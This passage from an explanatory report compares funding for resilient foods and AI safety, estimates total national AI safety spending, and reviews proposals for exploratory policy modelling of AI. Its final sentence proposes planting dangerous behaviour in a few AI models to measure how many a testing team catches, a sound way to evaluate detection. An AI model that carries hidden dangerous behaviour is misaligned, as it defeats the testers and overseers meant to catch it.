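Spending the full $100 million on foods is the worse choice in five of the nine futures and ties in one. For the next dollar, all the figures are 25 times higher, so foods are the better choice in every future, by a factor of more than three even in the bottom right corner. A funder who is unsure when AGI will arrive could therefore still support a small foods programme.

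The size of the AI safety field could change this. If only 100 people were working on AI safety when AGI arrived, instead of 500, an extra researcher would be worth five times as much, and the next dollar would be better spent on AI safety in that corner of the table too. With 2,000 people, an extra researcher would be worth a quarter as much, and foods would do better throughout the table.

### How much to spend on AI safety in total

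The same model of AI safety can give a rough answer to a question that comes before any ranking, which is how much a country should spend on AI safety altogether. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar lowers the risk by *k*/*S*, where *S* is total spending so far and *k* is a constant. If preventing the catastrophe is worth *V* dollars, the country should keep spending until the next dollar buys exactly one dollar of benefit:

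*V* × *k*/*S* = 1, so *S* = *k* × *V*.

Doubling the work averts 3 per cent of a 5.4 per cent risk, or 0.16 percentage points. Dividing that by the natural logarithm of 2 gives a *k* of about 0.0024. At the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley use, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $2,310 trillion. On these figures, the United States should spend about $5.4 trillion.

That answer is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the catastrophe would come in 30 years, discounting at 7 per cent a year lowers the figure to about $700 billion. If doubling the work averts only 0.1 per cent of bad outcomes, the bottom of the study's range, the figure falls to about $24 billion.

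All three sums are well above $3 billion, which supports the claim by Denkenberger and colleagues that AI safety should get more money even if future generations are given no weight. But $5.4 trillion would fund 900,000 researchers for their whole careers, and nobody has reason to think that returns stay logarithmic up to that level of spending. The ministry could not use even a reliable total to choose which measures to buy, because AI safety is still a single product in this model.

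### Proposals for exploratory modelling

Deep-uncertainty methods seem to suit a problem on which experts disagree so much, and several people have proposed using them for AI policy. Searches for a finished study that tests real AI measures this way found only proposals. An early advocate, asked whether anyone had tried it, said nobody had. In 2026 another proponent had seen many AI scenarios and probability forecasts but no computational exploratory modelling.

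The earlier proposal would start with an agent-based model, a simulation in which developers, regulators, governments and the public each follow their own rules and react to one another. Analysts would then list:

- what nobody controls, such as how fast AI improves, how many secret projects exist and how much computing power AGI needs;
- what policymakers could do, such as monitoring the supply of AI chips, requiring audits, licensing developers or paying for safety research;
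- what they care about, such as the rate of harmful failures, economic effects and the cost of complying with the rules.

A search algorithm would look for combinations of policies that no other combination beats on every goal. Analysts would first run the search on futures in which things go badly, then test the best combinations in tens of thousands of other futures. The output would be a set of trade-offs and a list of the conditions under which each policy fails.

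The 2026 proposal focuses more on preparation. Its author imagines a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The right recommendation for a think tank would depend on whether the factories survive, who governs in Washington, whether America has stockpiled chips, and how far ahead each country is. A few hand-written scenarios can't cover all the combinations, so the author would use Robust Decision Making to find those in which a policy fails. Staff could then prepare for them. The author suggests free software that think tanks could adapt, or a consultancy that adapts it for them.

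The proposal also lists what might go wrong. Think tanks may not have time to use the software. If they all relied on the same model, they would all miss the same things, whereas today they make different mistakes. AI companies could run the public version to predict what their critics will do.

A harder problem is finding evidence for the model's rules. RAND could check its model of the Californian water supply against decades of rainfall records. Nobody has comparable records of how a developer behaves when it is months from AGI and a regulator threatens its licence. An analyst would have to invent that rule, and the results of thousands of runs would depend on it. The method is more promising for narrower questions where some historical evidence exists, such as how chip companies respond to export controls.

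### Why there are so few applications

The main reason is probably a shortage of inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues could look up the price of a pilot plant or a shortwave radio, but their two industry models differed thirteenfold on how much good the preparations would do. For most AI measures, analysts have neither a price nor an agreed description. "AI safety research" could mean hundreds of projects, and a study that separated them would need an estimate for each.

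The work also goes out of date quickly. The foods study appeared in February 2022, and some of its AI inputs were doubtful within a few years. A water agency, by contrast, can use the same model for a decade with small corrections.

GCRI has long experience of such analysis but recommends continuing it only when the results look likely to guide a decision. Building a large model can take money and skilled people away from the measures themselves, and that effort is wasted if officials would have made the same choice without it.

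Janzwood says that governments and funding bodies are desperate for rigorous guidance on dividing their research money, but he warns that a policymaker who reads "84% confidence" may think it comes from repeated experiments. He suggests adding a phrase such as "high confidence" for general readers. This would be easier to read, but readers still wouldn't know that the number is partly based on eight survey responses.

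The argument for doing the analysis anyway is that funders have to choose with or without it, and a published model lets other people check the reasoning. Denkenberger and colleagues put their models online, so anyone who thinks $86 million is far too little can enter a larger number and see how the results change.

Even a poor model can show which fact is most worth finding out. The two industry models differ most in how much of the loss the preparations would prevent, which is 3 per cent in one and 40 per cent in the other. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest testing the instructions on untrained people, which would cost little and could narrow that gap. Before paying for a full testing unit, the ministry could run a similar trial by hiding dangerous behaviour in a few AI models, giving them to a small team of testers, and counting how many the team catches.
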